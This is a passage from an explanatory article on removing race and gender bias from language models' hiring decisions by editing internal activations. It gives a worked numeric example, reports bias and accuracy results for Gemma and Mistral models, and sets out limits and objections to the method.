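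$$\tilde{d}^l = \frac{r_+^l - r_-^l}{\sigma^l + \epsilon}, \qquad u^l = \frac{\tilde{d}^l}{\lVert \tilde{d}^l \rVert}$$
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction. The projection $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how far a vector $v$ extends along $u$:
$$b^l = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle r_+^l, u^l \rangle + \langle r_-^l, u^l \rangle\right)$$
4. While the model processes a resume, move the projection of each activation $v^l$ to the midpoint:
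$$v'^l = v^l - \left(\langle v^l, u^l \rangle - b^l\right)u^l$$

Karvonen and Marks calculated one direction for race and one for gender, and subtracted both corrections at every token and layer. They computed the averages from the short scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, so the resume experiments tested whether the directions also worked on a different kind of text.

Suppose activations had two components instead of thousands, with an average of (8, 7) for texts about Black people and (2, 3) for texts about white people. The difference is (6, 4). If the components have standard deviations of 10 and 5, dividing each component of the difference by its standard deviation gives (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. The two averages have projections of 10.4 and 3.6 along this direction, so the midpoint is 7.

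One resume produces (12, 6) with a Black name and (6, 2) with a white name. Suppose the model offers an interview when the two numbers add up to at least 10.

| Version | Original | Sum | Projection | Edited | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black name | (12, 6) | 18 | 12.0 | (9, 2) | 11 |
| White name | (6, 2) | 8 | 5.2 | (7.08, 3.44) | 10.52 |

For the Black-named version, the projection is 5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4). For the white-named version, it is 1.8 below the midpoint, so the edit adds (1.08, 1.44). Only the Black-named version gets an interview before the edit, but both do afterwards.

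Setting the projections to zero would also remove the difference along this direction. But the sums would then be 1.2 and 0.72, and the model would reject both versions. Zeroing the directions also caused problems in early trials, where it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edited versions in the example still differ slightly because dividing by the standard deviations changed the direction, so it no longer matches the raw difference between the averages. A stricter method called LEACE makes the overall group averages identical, but the groups can still differ in opposite directions among strong and weak applicants. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes removing an attribute overall from removing it within each category of the task.

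### What the edit changed in hiring

The next table shows the four open models with Meta's text, before and after the edit. A positive gap means the model favoured white candidates or men. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Race gap, names | Race gap, college | Gender gap | MMLU | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | −2.1 to +0.5 | −2.3 to −0.3 | −0.3 to +0.5 | 75.7% to 75.2% | 79.6% to 79.3% |
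| Gemma-3 12B | −10.3 to −0.2 | −7.6 to +2.1 | −2.6 to −0.7 | 73.2% to 69.5% | 53.5% to 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −3.8 to −0.5 | −2.6 to −1.0 | −2.0 to −1.1 | 77.3% to 76.2% | 83.1% to 86.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 to +0.6 | −7.6 to +1.0 | −6.8 to −2.4 | 79.9% to 79.8% | 39.7% to 32.9% |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Those figures are averages over the four instructions, but an employer would use just one, and the bias with a single instruction can exceed 2.5 points. With the instruction to check hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it. Each single-instruction figure comes from only about 220 pairs, so chance may explain the increase.

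Even so, this is strong evidence that the activations carry usable information about race and gender, and that this information influences the decisions. With General Motors' culture text and the top-10-percent rule, the edit also reduced racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than 1 point. A control that edited an unrelated direction would have made the evidence stronger, but Karvonen and Marks don't report one.

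The edit also changed overall acceptance rates. Gemma-3 12B's rose by 13.5 percentage points, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to correcting the bias. Yet raising the white candidates' rate to match the Black candidates' would have added only about 5 points. In Mistral, the gap closed almost entirely because the interview rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5 to 32.7 percent, while the white rate barely changed. An employer could reset the hiring threshold after such an edit, but would first have to notice the shift.

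### Do the directions carry over to other tasks?

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They trained a search to find a group of directions in each model that encoded race, then replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average across races. This cut Gemma 2B's bias score by 58 percent in university admissions and 38 percent in hiring. Editing the directions found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when they presented the same admissions data as a bulleted list, the edit made the model reject nearly everyone.

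Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token. Either difference could explain why one edit generalized better than the other. An employer can't assume that an edit will still work with a new resume template without testing it.

*MANCE* (2026), which proposes edits adapted to individual examples, compared a single overall gender direction with the directions around each one. The angle between them averaged 52 to 56 degrees, where 0 would mean perfect agreement and 90 none. Editing only the overall direction may narrow an average gap while leaving gender information in many individual records.

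Activation steering has also helped with dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that it outperformed prompting on every bias measure in six models, though it reduced one measure of the preference for standard English by only 7 to 21 percent. The paper tested how models handle language, not how they make decisions about applicants.

No published study appears to have tried affine concept editing on loan files or network alerts. Tripathy and Buckmann amplified a race-related direction in mortgage decisions, but didn't test whether neutralising it would prevent the gap that some prompts created.

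### Objections to editing

Editing requires access to a model's internal activations, which customers of closed models don't have. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but could edit only the open models. A developer could apply the edit before selling access, though customers would then have to rely on the developer's tests.

An edit also covers only the attributes someone chose. Karvonen and Marks treated race as Black or white and gender as male or female, and didn't test age or disability. Their edit also hasn't been shown to protect applicants who write imperfect English. The automated search for unverbalised biases found that imperfect English led some models to refuse loans. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection.

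The same work points out that a protected attribute can be entangled with information the task needs. Suppose a hospital is hiring someone to run a blood-pressure programme for Black women, and one applicant's resume lists experience running such a programme. An internal edit at every token also changes how the model represents that experience, whereas deleting the applicant's name would leave that line of the resume intact.

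This problem is harder if group membership affects a model's estimate of competence. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* tested three smaller models on a version of the same hiring task. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups, but an internal measure of expertise did. Steering against that measure lowered Gemma-2 9B's hiring rate from 78.4 to 52.7 percent. Removing the measure could discard what an employer wants to assess, so an edit would have to remove the influence of race or gender on it.

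Neither MMLU scores nor equal interview rates can show whether an edited model still chooses the better candidates. MMLU doesn't test how well a model judges applicants. Karvonen and Marks couldn't check the edited models' choices because they had no independent ratings of the candidates.
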